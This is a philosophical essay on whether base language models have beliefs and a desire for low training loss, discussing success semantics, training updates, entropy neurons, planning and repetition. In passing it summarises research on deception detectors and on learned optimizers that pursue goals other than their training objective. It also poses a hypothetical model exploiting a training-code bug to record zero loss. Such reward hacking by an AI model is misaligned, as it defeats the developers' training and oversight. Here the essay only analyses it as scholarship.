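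This breaks the circle that Papineau described as one equation with two unknowns, but it requires many more choices and an assumption about how the woman makes them. Ramsey knew that people don't always choose as his formula requires, and called it a "useful approximation to the truth".

Neither the choices nor the assumed desire is easy to find in a base model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that language models may not have preferences, can't receive a payment, and might not care about money even if they could receive it. One could write the bicycle gamble into a prompt, but a base model would continue the prompt as text, and the continuation might show what a person in the story would choose rather than what the model would.

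### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Even if a model chose exactly as Ramsey supposed, its next-token probabilities would not determine its beliefs. Suppose it wants low loss, but cares twice as much about its loss when the next token is "Sydney". It then does best to give Sydney a higher probability than its actual degree of belief. If its degrees of belief are about 0.73 for Canberra, 0.21 for Sydney and 0.06 for everything else, its best output is 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. This is the same output as before, but the beliefs are quite different. Other weights would give different beliefs again for the same output. Ramsey's method avoids this problem by using prizes that are worth the same to the agent whether or not the proposition is true, but a base model's only prize is its loss.

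The observer can vary the kind of desire they assume as well as its strength. Suppose the model wants to mislead. Continuing the plain prompt with "Canberra" then fulfils its desire if Canberra is not the capital, so the belief behind the output is that Canberra is not the capital. This one output is not evidence against a desire to mislead, though such a desire may seem far-fetched.

Even more explanations fit the same behaviour if we don't assume that the agent chooses well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the result of what an agent wants and how it turns its wants into choices. They show that the same behaviour always fits many combinations of the two. An agent that always does what is best by its own standard behaves exactly like an agent with the opposite standard that always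 does what is worst by that standard. Both behave like a third agent that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably identify the right one, because Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some plainly wrong explanations are about as simple as any. They conclude that we need assumptions about the agent that don't come from observing it.

We can usually assume that an animal is concerned with feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, so we can work out what it believes from what it does. We can make similar assumptions about people. With a language model, we are uncertain about both its goals and its beliefs, and have only its actions to go on. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make this comparison in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* while discussing the examples needed for a detector of deliberate deception. Researchers must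 be able to label these examples confidently as deceptive or honest, and the correct label depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

Even a model's actions are weaker evidence of its beliefs than an animal's actions are. We can catch a person in a lie when their actions contradict what they said. A model that only converses has no clear line between doing and saying, as Smith and colleagues note. If it contradicts itself, for example by answering both "Canberra" and "Sydney", there is no obvious way to decide which answer expresses what it believes.

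### Which further prompts would help

More prompts can rule out some combinations of belief and desire. Given "My brother, who gets every capital wrong, wrote that the capital of Australia is", a model that wanted to name the real capital should still give "Canberra" a high probability. A model that wanted low loss, or wanted to speak as the writer would, should not. Rewordings such as "Australia's parliament sits in the city of" would show whether the preference for Canberra depends on one familiar phrase.

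Low loss and the imagined writer are harder to tell apart, because most text is simply what its writer wrote. A badly scanned newspaper might help. If the column breaks off after "The capital of Australia is", the next token in the file may be a page number or part of an advertisement. A model that wanted low loss should give some probability to these, but no writer would have meant to put them there. (One could reply that the model was speaking as whoever, or whatever, produced the file. With a broad enough notion of a writer, the two desires give the same results everywhere.)

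Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test this approach on models that follow instructions. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case. In some, they asked how likely something was. In others, they asked for a decision and stated either how bad each kind of mistake would be or the odds of a bet. They used the answers to some of the prompts to infer a single number for each case, which they treated as the model's degree of belief, and then predicted the remaining answers from it. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable.

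This is good evidence that one degree of belief can account for many different answers. Like Ramsey's, the method varies the stakes and holds the belief fixed, but here the prompt supplies the stakes. It therefore works only to the extent that the model adopts the stakes and odds described in the prompt, and base models are unreliable at following instructions. Smolin and Wilder also had to restrict how the degree of belief could affect the answers, because without a restriction, they note, a single number could encode any behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's preferences together with its errors, such as lapses and a tendency to repeat itself, and also assumes in advance what form these can take. These assumptions seem reasonable in both cases, but as Armstrong and Mindermann would expect, they don't come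 from the behaviour.

A prompt may also change the belief it was supposed to test. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's post-trained model, that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had a different effect. They take this as a sign that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, rather than just giving it an order. But a model that only wanted to obey might behave the same way, because the two prompts are also different orders: "pretend" allows for stopping later and "you are" doesn't. The tourist prompt is similarly ambiguous for a base model. It may change what the model believes, whom it is imitating, or just which text it is predicting.

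Levinstein and Herrmann think that clever prompting can't solve this problem, because the model can respond to anything in a prompt. They later proposed looking for beliefs inside the network. Suppose researchers found one internal state that raised the probability of "Canberra" after the plain prompt and of "Sydney" after the tourist prompt, and that altering it changed both outputs. This would suggest that the model uses the same information about Australia in both cases, and would count against the crude desire to name the capital every time. It wouldn't distinguish the desire for low loss from the one based on the imagined writer, since a model with either desire could use what it knows about Australia to predict what a well-informed person would write.

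## Whether minimizing loss belongs to the model or to its training

Training lowers a base model's loss whether or not the model wants it to. A desire for low loss would still explain the model's probabilities well, because an agent with that desire does best by reporting its real degrees of belief. To judge whether the model has this desire, we have to separate what the network does during training from what other code does to it.

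### One training step

Suppose again that an existing text runs "She put the keys in her bag". A training step goes roughly like this:

1. A program draws the text from the training data.
2. The network receives "She put the keys in her" and gives every token a probability. Say it gives "pocket" 0.40, "bag" 0.25, "purse" 0.20 and everything else together 0.15.
3. Code outside the network looks up the probability of "bag", the token that actually comes next, and computes the loss: −ln(0.25) ≈ 1.386.
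4. This code works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.
5. It discards the loss, perhaps after writing it to a log for the engineers, and the program draws another text.

In practice, the code handles many texts at once and averages the results. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026), a paper about training models on example responses, gives the formula for the fourth step. The same formula applies in pretraining. The step pushes up the score for "bag" in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and pushes down the score for every other token in proportion to that token's probability. If the code could change these scores directly, a step of a suitable size would raise the probability of "bag" from 0.25 to 0.30 and lower that of "pocket" from 0.40 to about 0.36. The network's loss on the same words would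 then be −ln(0.30) ≈ 1.204.

The loss, 1.386 in this example, appears in neither the network's input nor its output. Once "bag" is part of the input, the network could in principle compare it with its earlier prediction, since attention gives it access to its earlier calculations. But the result would be the network's own estimate, which the training code would not use. In ordinary use, nothing needs to compute a loss.

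### Low loss and the checklist

The loss depends only on the text and the probabilities the model assigns to it, so we can tell when it is low without knowing what the model believes. It is less clear how low the loss would have to be to fulfill a desire for low loss. No model can keep its loss at zero, because most text is not fully predictable, and no other value stands out as the threshold.

A desire must also be a state of the system itself. The instruction to reduce the loss is part of the training code, so we need to find something in the network that could be a desire for low loss. Almost everything in the network helps to make its probabilities accurate, including whatever it has learned about keys and bags. A woman can lose her craving for cherries and still believe that there are some on the table, but it is hard to say what would have to be removed from a base model for it to lose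 its desire for low loss and keep its knowledge.

A defender could answer that some part of the network must turn its information into probabilities, and that this part is the desire. It does combine with the network's other states, because different information leads to different probabilities. If the information is accurate, the loss will be low, so this part seems to satisfy the desire principle. But it would satisfy the principle equally well as a desire to write what the author would write. Although the fulfilment condition of low loss is independent of the model's beliefs, our reason for attributing that particular desire to the network depends on them. Whyte used reinforcing satisfaction to avoid this kind of circularity.

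On Whyte's account, fulfilment makes a basic desire go away. In training, the update shrinks as the loss falls. If the network had given "bag" a probability of 0.99, the push on its score would have been proportional to only 0.01. This is a little like an appetite fading as someone eats, but hunger sends the woman to the table before she eats. The update comes after the network has produced its probabilities, so it plays no part in producing them.

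Fulfilment must also strengthen the behaviour that led to it. In the example, the network favoured "pocket", but the update strengthened "bag". It is as if the woman had looked for cherries in the fridge, and someone who knew where they were had changed her habits so that she would go to the table next time. The update is also largest when the network has done worst. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes the general difference, which is that feedback in supervised learning specifies the correct output, while a system in reinforcement learning receives only a number, the reward, for what it did. Butlin counts next-word prediction as very like supervised learning, because the actual next word serves as the correct answer.

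A finished model may still have a desire even though it has stopped learning. Butlin thinks a system trained by reinforcement learning still has goals after its engineers freeze it, because its outputs still result from the right kind of history. He denies that base models have goals, but his reason is that their outputs during training never affect their later inputs.

### Prediction rewritten as reinforcement

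The strongest argument for a desire for low loss is that pretraining can be described as reinforcement learning after all. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, show how. Imagine that the network draws a token itself. If the token matches the text, the network receives a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to that token. If not, it receives nothing. Training then makes each drawn token more likely in proportion to its reward. Tokens that don't match have no effect, and the token that does match comes up with probability p, so on average

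update = p × (1/p) × (push towards the actual token) = push towards the actual token

Ordinary training makes exactly this update. In the example, the network would draw "bag" a quarter of the time and receive a reward of 4 for each draw. Someone who attributes the desire to the model can therefore say that training reinforces correct predictions trillions of times, as food reinforces a chicken's habits.

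But the model would have no reason to want this reward, because its average value is always 1, however good or bad the predictions are. The reward shrinks as the probability grows, so the average is 0.25 × 4 = 1 before the update and 0.30 × 3.33 = 1 afterwards. Training still works because the code holds the reward at 4 while it calculates the update, and only then replaces it with the new value. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* likewise cautions that such a formula reproduces the direction of the update but need not equal the quantity that training reduces.

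The size of the reward also depends on how we describe the process, whereas the amount of food a chicken gets in training does not. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats training on example responses as reinforcement in which the tokens come from the fixed data instead of from the model, and each token gets a credit of 1. For "bag", that makes the reward 1 rather than 4, although the weights change in the same way. This description also means that the credit rewards the behaviour of whoever wrote the text.

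Wu and colleagues also changed the reward. One version gave a larger reward for a correct token, about 4.4 instead of 4 when the token's probability was 0.25, and another gave about 3.3. They trained models with one to twenty billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The average loss fell to similarly low values in each case, but the first version made the models more confident and the second made them less confident. If training on a reward were enough to make a model want it, these models would want different things, even though they all predict text about equally well. A low loss is therefore poor evidence that a model wants low loss in particular.

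Training does strengthen a disposition to produce certain tokens after certain words because those tokens match the text, which is a kind of reinforcement. But Whyte's account also requires a state in the network that caused the behaviour and that success then removed, and rewriting the formula doesn't provide one.

### Signals of uncertainty inside the network

A measure of the network's own uncertainty might be such a state. When a model's probabilities reflect its actual uncertainty, its expected loss equals their entropy, which measures how widely they are spread. In the earlier example about Canberra, the entropy was 0.824. A network that tracked its entropy would in effect be estimating its coming loss, and the estimate might work like hunger, rising until the network acted to reduce it.

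Networks carry information about how uncertain their predictions are. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) examined two base models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia. In their middle layers, the path traced by the network's internal numbers from one token to the next tends to bend more sharply when the coming prediction is less certain. This correlation doesn't show that the network does anything about its uncertainty.

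In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found parts of the network that do affect the model's confidence. These "entropy neurons" are in the last layer and have large weights, but they add to the network's final list of numbers in a direction that has almost no direct effect on any token's score. The network rescales this list to a standard size before computing the scores, so the neurons' addition shrinks everything else in it. This moves the scores closer together without changing their order. For example, halving the scores behind probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 gives about 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14, so the model still favours the same token but with less confidence.

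Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy of itself. The model detected the repetition and became very confident about what came next. When the researchers stopped one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its usual level, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model's prediction was right, but prevented a large loss when the model was confidently wrong. Disabling the parts of the network that detect repetition made the neuron much less active, which suggests that it responds to a signal from them.

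A drive to reduce uncertainty would have had the opposite effect. A defender could reply that the model wants low loss, not certainty, and an agent with that desire would indeed hedge against large losses. But training would also have kept a neuron that hedged automatically, since hedging lowered the average loss. A pupil likewise protects the eye by narrowing, without any desire to protect it. To show that the hedging came from a desire, we would need to find that the network kept its loss low by other means when hedging stopped working, which these experiments don't test.

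*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), from Google DeepMind, is better evidence that confidence can affect what a model does. The researchers let models decline to answer questions. Artificially raising the internal signal of confidence made the models decline less often, and lowering it made them decline more often. But declining to answer does not make a model less uncertain. A belief about its chances of being right, combined with a desire to avoid wrong answers, could produce the same behaviour, so the result supports treating confidence as something like a belief. The result also depends on a task that lets the model abstain, whereas in pretraining a base model has to give probabilities for every token.

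One might object that this asks for too much similarity to hunger. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book arguing that ChatGPT has a mind, Cappelen and Dever (2025) discuss a looser approach, on which a desire is whatever has enough of several typical features. One such feature is that information about whether the desire is fulfilled tends to capture the agent's attention. A base model's attention operation favours earlier tokens that help it predict the next one. Those tokens carry information about how the text continues, but nothing in the operation singles out information about the model's own performance, such as whether its loss is low.

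### The training objective and the model's own objective

Researchers in AI safety have a general version of this distinction. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues separated the objective by which training selects a system from any objective that the trained system itself pursues. They called the first the base objective and the second the mesa-objective, and they were mainly concerned that a system might do well in training while pursuing something else. For a base model, the base objective is low loss. It doesn't follow that the model has an objective of its own, or that its objective is low loss if it does have one. (They reserved the term "mesa-objective" for systems that search through options internally and choose the one that scores best. Success semantics doesn't require a search, so a model could fail to qualify on their definition and still have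 a desire.)

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by Alex Turner, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. Turner was answering people who assumed that a system trained with rewards would come to want reward. He describes reward as shaping a network by strengthening whatever computations led up to it. A system counts as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward over the task itself, not just if it is good at getting reward. For example, such a system would take the reward for eating a pizza without getting the pizza.

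We can adapt this test to a base model. Suppose the model has somehow learned that a bug in the training code will record a loss of zero whenever it gives the token "banana" a probability of 1. If the model wanted low loss, it would give "banana" that probability whatever the text said. It seems much more likely that the model would just predict the text and still give "bag" a probability of 0.25, since nothing in normal training would have prepared it to sacrifice good predictions for low loss.

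In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts a system's tendencies directly according to the rewards, without building a separate model of what will be rewarded. Others thought the original claim was too broad. The online forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The dispute matters less for base models than for other systems because, as Wu and colleagues showed, pretraining is equivalent to a policy-gradient method in which every episode lasts a single step, so it falls within Turner's narrower claim.

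Steven Byrnes considers the systems that Turner's note excludes. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he imagines an agent with desires and a demon that edits them. The demon sees the reward signal and adjusts any desire that is stronger or weaker than the reward warrants. The agent and the demon together form a system that maximizes reward, but the agent alone generally wants other things, such as candy. The agent could come to want reward for its own sake if it happened to be thinking about the reward signal when the demon made a change. However, if the agent's desire for candy already predicts the rewards correctly, the demon has nothing to correct, so later discovering that candy triggers a reward signal won't automatically make the agent want the signal.

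A similar reason may explain why a base model is unlikely to acquire a desire for low loss. Its training text includes articles about language models, so it may well represent what loss is. But training would turn this knowledge into a desire only if the desire improved the model's predictions. A network that already has the information to predict "bag" can do so directly, and wanting low loss would not improve the prediction. This argument is not a proof, because a network might predict better if it had a general tendency to work harder on difficult words. Still, the systems Byrnes describes have a built-in place for desires and a built-in planning procedure, and a base model has neither unless training happens to produce them.

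*Two notions of a goal*, a later essay on the same forum, distinguishes the success metrics used in training from the target states that a trained agent acts to bring about. An agent that has stopped learning, as a base model has when training ends, can still choose actions to reach its target states, but it no longer changes in response to its success. People pursue target states and learn from their success at the same time, which may be why the two are easy to confuse.

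### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Evolution is the usual illustration of the difference. Natural selection favoured ancestors who had surviving descendants, but it left us with a taste for sugar, a fear of heights and a liking for sex. Few people want as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. If selection for reproductive success didn't make us want reproductive success, training for low loss needn't make a model want low loss.

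Evolution is a good counterexample to the general claim that a process's standard becomes a desire in whatever it produces, but it is less useful as a guide to what training produces. Butlin notes that selection acts on populations, in which some traits become more common than others, whereas learning acts on a single system. Cappelen and Dever describe a set of weights as being "born", facing the training data, and passing on more or less of itself according to its score, which makes training sound more like breeding than it is. In an ordinary training run, no rival networks compete, and instead of relying on random mutations, the code calculates a change to each weight that should lower the loss. We might therefore expect a model's behaviour to fit low loss more closely than human behaviour fits reproduction, but that behaviour still need not come from a desire for low loss.

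*Two notions of a goal* argues that the comparison with evolution is unhelpful for another reason. We are born with a few target states, such as suckling, but learn most of them from feedback during our lives, using learning mechanisms that evolution supplied. Pretraining is more like the way someone comes to like coffee.

The comparison is also misleading because it suggests that training must have given a base model some desires, even if not the desire for low loss. Selection for surviving descendants produced creatures with desires because desires helped them to survive. Hunger, for example, made our ancestors look for the food their bodies needed. A base model in training doesn't need anything that it could go and get, and its predictions don't change the next token of the text or which text it is given next. We would need a separate reason to think that desires help to predict text.

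### Whether the training process or its designers want low loss

If the network doesn't want low loss, perhaps the training process does. It comes close to meeting the first requirements on the checklist. Its code has a fixed rule for reducing the loss, which it applies using an estimate of how each weight affects the loss. The code raises a weight if it estimates that doing so will lower the loss, and lowers the weight if it estimates that raising it would increase the loss. Under the belief principle, this estimate would be a belief about the weight.

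But a thermostat does much the same with its reading of the temperature. Whyte's account excludes both the thermostat and the training process, because success doesn't make either more likely to repeat what worked. The training code applies the same rule after a good step as after a bad one. Someone with a very undemanding notion of desire might still accept that the training process wants low loss. But that desire would pair with the training process's beliefs about weights, not with the model's beliefs about Australia.

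A defender could count the network and the training code as one system, as Byrnes does with the agent and the demon. The network's information about Australia would then help a system that wants low loss to achieve it. On this view, though, the desire belongs to something that exists only during training. Once the engineers switched off the training code, there would be no desire to pair with the finished model's states. It would be odd if "Canberra" expressed a belief before the switch-off but not after it, since the weights would be the same.

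The engineers who train a model have desires in the ordinary sense. They choose the loss and worry when it rises, but most of them want low loss only because it tends to produce a useful model. Wu and colleagues altered the reward because they wanted models that would later learn to reason better, and they found that concentrating the probability on fewer tokens helped. The engineers' desires also have limited influence on the finished weights. Cappelen and Dever point out that programmers design the code deliberately but can't survey the enormous amount of training text or foresee the weights that come out. An engineer's desire for low loss is a state of the engineer, not of the network. It combines with her own beliefs and may lead her to buy more computers or clean up the data.

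## Whether a base model steers its text towards what it can predict

If a base model wanted low loss, the text it generates might show this. The sampling code adds each generated token to the model's input, so early tokens affect how predictable later ones are. A model that wanted low loss could therefore favour openings that lead to continuations that are easy to predict, whereas a model that merely predicted text would have no reason to.

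When a model generates new text, there is no existing continuation to check its predictions against, so strictly there is no loss. But we can apply the same formula to the token that the code draws, and call the result the token's surprise. A desire for low loss would most naturally extend to a desire for low surprise in the model's own text.

### A choice between two openings

Imagine training texts that are only two tokens long. Half of them begin with A and half with B. After A comes one of ten tokens, all equally common. After B the same token always follows. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The total surprise of a text, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is then:

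- for a text starting with A, −ln 0.5 − ln 0.1 ≈ 0.693 + 2.303 = 2.996
- for a text starting with B, −ln 0.5 − ln 1 ≈ 0.693 + 0 = 0.693

If the model wanted low surprise and could act on this desire, it would always write B. If it only predicts, the sampling code will draw A and B about equally often. Predictable text alone wouldn't prove that the model has this desire, since a model trained on tide tables should write predictable text anyway. We would have to find that the model chooses B more often than the writers of its training text did.

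### What training on existing text rewards

Let q be the probability that the model gives to B as the first token, and assume that it has already learned what follows each opening. Its average loss on the training texts is

−0.5 ln(1 − q) − 0.5 ln q + 0.5 ln 10

The last term is the loss on the second token. It doesn't contain q, because half of the texts begin with A whatever the model predicts. The other two terms are smallest when q is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 1.844. Raising q to 0.9 increases the average loss to 2.355.

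The result is quite different if we average over texts that the model writes itself. The average surprise is then

−(1 − q) ln(1 − q) − q ln q + (1 − q) ln 10

This is also 1.844 when q is 0.5, but it falls to 0.555 when q is 0.9 and to zero when q is 1. The hard second token now appears only as often as the model writes A, so training on this objective would teach the model to avoid A.

Pretraining uses the first kind of average. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the training loss as a sum over the positions in a text, averaged over texts from a fixed source. The loss at each position depends on the weights and the earlier tokens, but not on what the model predicted for those tokens. So the loss does not reward an output for making later tokens easier to predict.

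The sum does reward learning to prepare for later tokens, which is easy to confuse with steering the text. Attention makes the network's calculations at one position available at later positions, so training also adjusts the early calculations to improve the later predictions. But a model can't learn from this that its outputs might change the later tokens.

A bias towards B would raise the loss, so training would tend to remove it, at least on text like the training text. A trained network might still do something that training never rewarded, and training constrains the model less when it is continuing its own strange or repetitive output.

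### Butlin's condition for agency

Butlin makes sensitivity to later inputs a general condition for being an agent. He starts from Dretske's theory, on which an output of a system is an action if:

- some internal state of the system tends to occur when its surroundings have a certain feature;
- the system learns to produce the output when it is in that state;
- it learns this partly because the state goes with that feature.

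For example, a bird has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view. After finding the pellets good to eat, it learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Its pecking is an action, and for Dretske the visual state has become something like a belief that there are red pellets ahead.

Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, also meets these conditions. It learns much as a base model does, except that the right answer is a picture's label instead of the next token. It may develop a pattern of activity that occurs when the picture shows a panda, and training connects that pattern to the output "panda" because that output is correct when the pattern occurs. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has a function, but so does a heart, which is not an agent.

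According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. On his "instrumental view", an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning. Information about how outputs change later inputs must influence this process, and the process must work to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

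Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, meets this condition. The system keeps an estimate of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. When an action leads to a situation where high rewards are available, the estimate for that action rises, even if the action earned no immediate reward. If we rewarded such a system for low surprise, it would learn a higher estimate for B because the token that follows B is easy to predict.

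Butlin concludes that base models, which he calls foundation models, are not agents. He accepts that their outputs become inputs when people use them to write long texts, so an ability to choose words for their later effects could be useful then. But they had no chance to learn this in training. In his view, even a model that looked several words ahead would not be an agent if it did so only to predict the next word better.

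Redescribing pretraining as reinforcement learning, as in the argument about drawn tokens and rewards, doesn't avoid this difficulty. In that description, each episode is a single draw, and the next input is the same whatever the model drew. Butlin discusses a similar task, the multi-armed bandit, in which a system chooses repeatedly among several options and learns which gives the most reward. He denies that solving it generally requires an agent, because the choices never change the situation.

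A harder case for Butlin is a predictor trained to copy an agent. Suppose reinforcement learning has produced a system that always writes B because the token after B is easy to predict, and we train a predictor on a record of that system's behaviour. The predictor will always write B too. Butlin says the copy is not an agent, because the instrumental value of B explains why the record contains so many B's but did not affect how the predictor learned from the record.

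This case matters because people wrote most of the text that base models learn from, and people choose words for the sake of later ones. For example, someone telling a joke chooses the set-up to suit the punchline. A base model that has learned to write set-ups resembles the copy.

A defender of success semantics need not accept Butlin's verdict on the copy, because the belief and desire principles concern what a state is disposed to do now. We could give the copy a new case in which the easy token follows A instead. If it still writes B, it has only picked up a habit. If it switches to A, and also chooses correctly in many other new cases, its behaviour depends on its information about what comes next in just the way a desire for predictable text would require. It would be odd to deny it the desire solely because of how it was trained. Butlin accepts such consequences, since he thinks a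 chance duplicate of a person would not at first be an agent either.

So his argument gives a good reason not to expect steering in a base model, but it can't rule out that a model learned the disposition from people who had it. We have to look at what trained models do to find out whether any did.

### Preparing for later tokens

Wu, Morris and Levine tested how far networks prepare for later tokens. A model's internal state at one position often contains information about tokens further on, and they compared two explanations for this. On the "pre-caching" explanation, the network calculates things it doesn't need yet because they will be useful later. On the "breadcrumbs" explanation, it calculates only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later as well. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" networks, in which the loss at a later position could not change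 the calculations at earlier ones.

Pre-caching was essential in an artificial task. The network read a series of numbers, and its answer sometimes had to combine a function of each of the previous ten. An ordinary two-layer network learned to compute the function for each number as it arrived, even though the result didn't help with the current answer. When 30% of the answers required combining these results, this network's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic version and 1.26 for a model that always answered zero.

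The difference was much smaller for ordinary language. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The average loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier text therefore didn't depend on deliberate preparation. When they further trained the Pythia models, which have between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights, the gap grew with size from the 70-million-weight model upwards, so larger models seem to prepare more.

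Later work also suggests that not every trace of a future token is a plan. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Google's Gemma 2 and tried to predict tokens up to five places ahead from its internal state. The features that looked most like pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than the features that helped predict the next token. How far ahead a network encodes tokens also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks trained on next-token prediction encoded mainly the next few tokens when they generated strings from an artificial grammar, but much more of the future when they had to find a path.

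In Wu, Morris and Levine's experiments, the later tokens were already fixed, so all this preparation was for text that the network couldn't influence, which is different from trying to steer the text.

### Planned words and rhymes

The best evidence that models choose words for the sake of later ones comes from poetry. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found signs of "rabbit" in the network at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they suppressed these signs, the model was much more likely to end with another rhyme, such as "habit", and the words leading up to the rhyme changed too, as in "His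 hunger was a powerful habit".

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a post-trained model, so this doesn't show whether training on prediction alone produces such plans. Maar and colleagues therefore tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, including the base versions of all but one. They averaged a model's internal numbers at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference to push the model from the first rhyme towards the second at a single token at the end of the first line. Without the push, Gemma 2 9B continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

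They also checked whether the middle of the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line to rhyme with. All the models, including the base versions, passed this test, but the base versions generally rhymed and planned less well than the post-trained ones.

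Other researchers have found less planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied post-trained Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "a" or "an" before naming the profession. Only the model with 14 billion weights reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Switching off its features for "accountant" made it worse at this, so it was using the later word to choose the earlier one. In couplets, however, large models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even they seldom shaped the line around it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to a small post-trained Gemma model, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" without any detectable plan. Some of these tests are more demanding than others, and it seems safest to say that base models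 plan a little in some tasks.

A model could plan perfectly without wanting its text to be predictable. Suppose that after the sentence about financial records, people write "accountant" 70% of the time, "auditor" 10% and "bookkeeper" 20%. The correct probability for "an" is then 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. A model can calculate this only by using information about the nouns, so it has to plan ahead just to predict the article. If it also wanted predictable text, its probability for "an" would differ from 0.8, because one article leads to a more predictable continuation than the other.

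The same applies to rhymes. Human poets choose words that lead up to their rhymes, so a good predictor of poetry should favour those words too, even though this sounds a lot like steering. Maar and colleagues count planning as successful if the intermediate words make the planned word more likely. None of these experiments measured whether the models favoured predictable endings more than poets do.

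There is a better case that the model wants the planned word itself. The internal state for "rabbit" combines with the model's information about English to produce a line that ends in "rabbit", roughly as the desire principle requires, and we can say what would fulfil it without mentioning the model's beliefs. But the state could equally be a prediction that the line will end in "rabbit", since a base model writes by predicting. Replacing a word halfway through the line so that "rabbit" no longer fits well might help tell these apart. If the model wants "rabbit", it should look for another way to reach it, whereas if it only expects "rabbit", it should change its prediction. Even if the model does want "rabbit", this is a desire for one word in one line, and it would do little to give content to the model's beliefs about Australia.

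### Why generated text gets stuck in loops

Base models sometimes repeat the same phrase over and over. Repeated text is very easy to predict, so this looks like what a system that wanted low surprise would do.

The sampling code partly explains the loops. They are most common under greedy decoding, where the code always takes the most probable token. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) notes that repetition tends to persist once it starts, especially with this setting. Suppose that, after a few repetitions, the model gives a probability of 0.99 to each token that continues the loop. Greedy decoding will then never leave the loop, whereas code that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities has a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 tokens (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

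Greedy decoding doesn't minimize the total surprise of a text, because the decoding code, which runs outside the network, looks only at the current token. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and the text that follows has a probability of 0.1 after A and 1 after B. The code would choose A, for a total surprise of 0.511 + 2.303 ≈ 2.81 nats, while choosing B would have given 0.92.

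But decoding can't be the whole explanation, because loops also occur when the code draws tokens at random. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a measure of how often a language model looped was 5.9% with random sampling and 26.6% with greedy decoding. Replacing two tokens near the start of the repetition reduced these figures to 0.7% and 10.8%. A system trying to reach repetitive text should often find another way into it after such a small change. With random sampling this mostly didn't happen, which suggests that the loops were accidental. The greedy result is less clear, since more than a third of the loops remained.

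*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found repetitive or otherwise degenerate passages in 6.8% of generated texts. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for Qwen's. The paper concludes that the loops are a systematic part of the models' behaviour rather than random decoding errors. This may well be right, but a systematic tendency can have many causes besides a desire.

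*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation for why language models produce repetitive text. The first attributes it to the training text. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on data sorted by how repetitive it was, and found that more repetitive data led to more repetitive output. Blocking attention to repeated words during training helped show that the link was causal. The second attributes repetition to the trained network, particularly to "induction heads", parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. How much each contributes is still unsettled.

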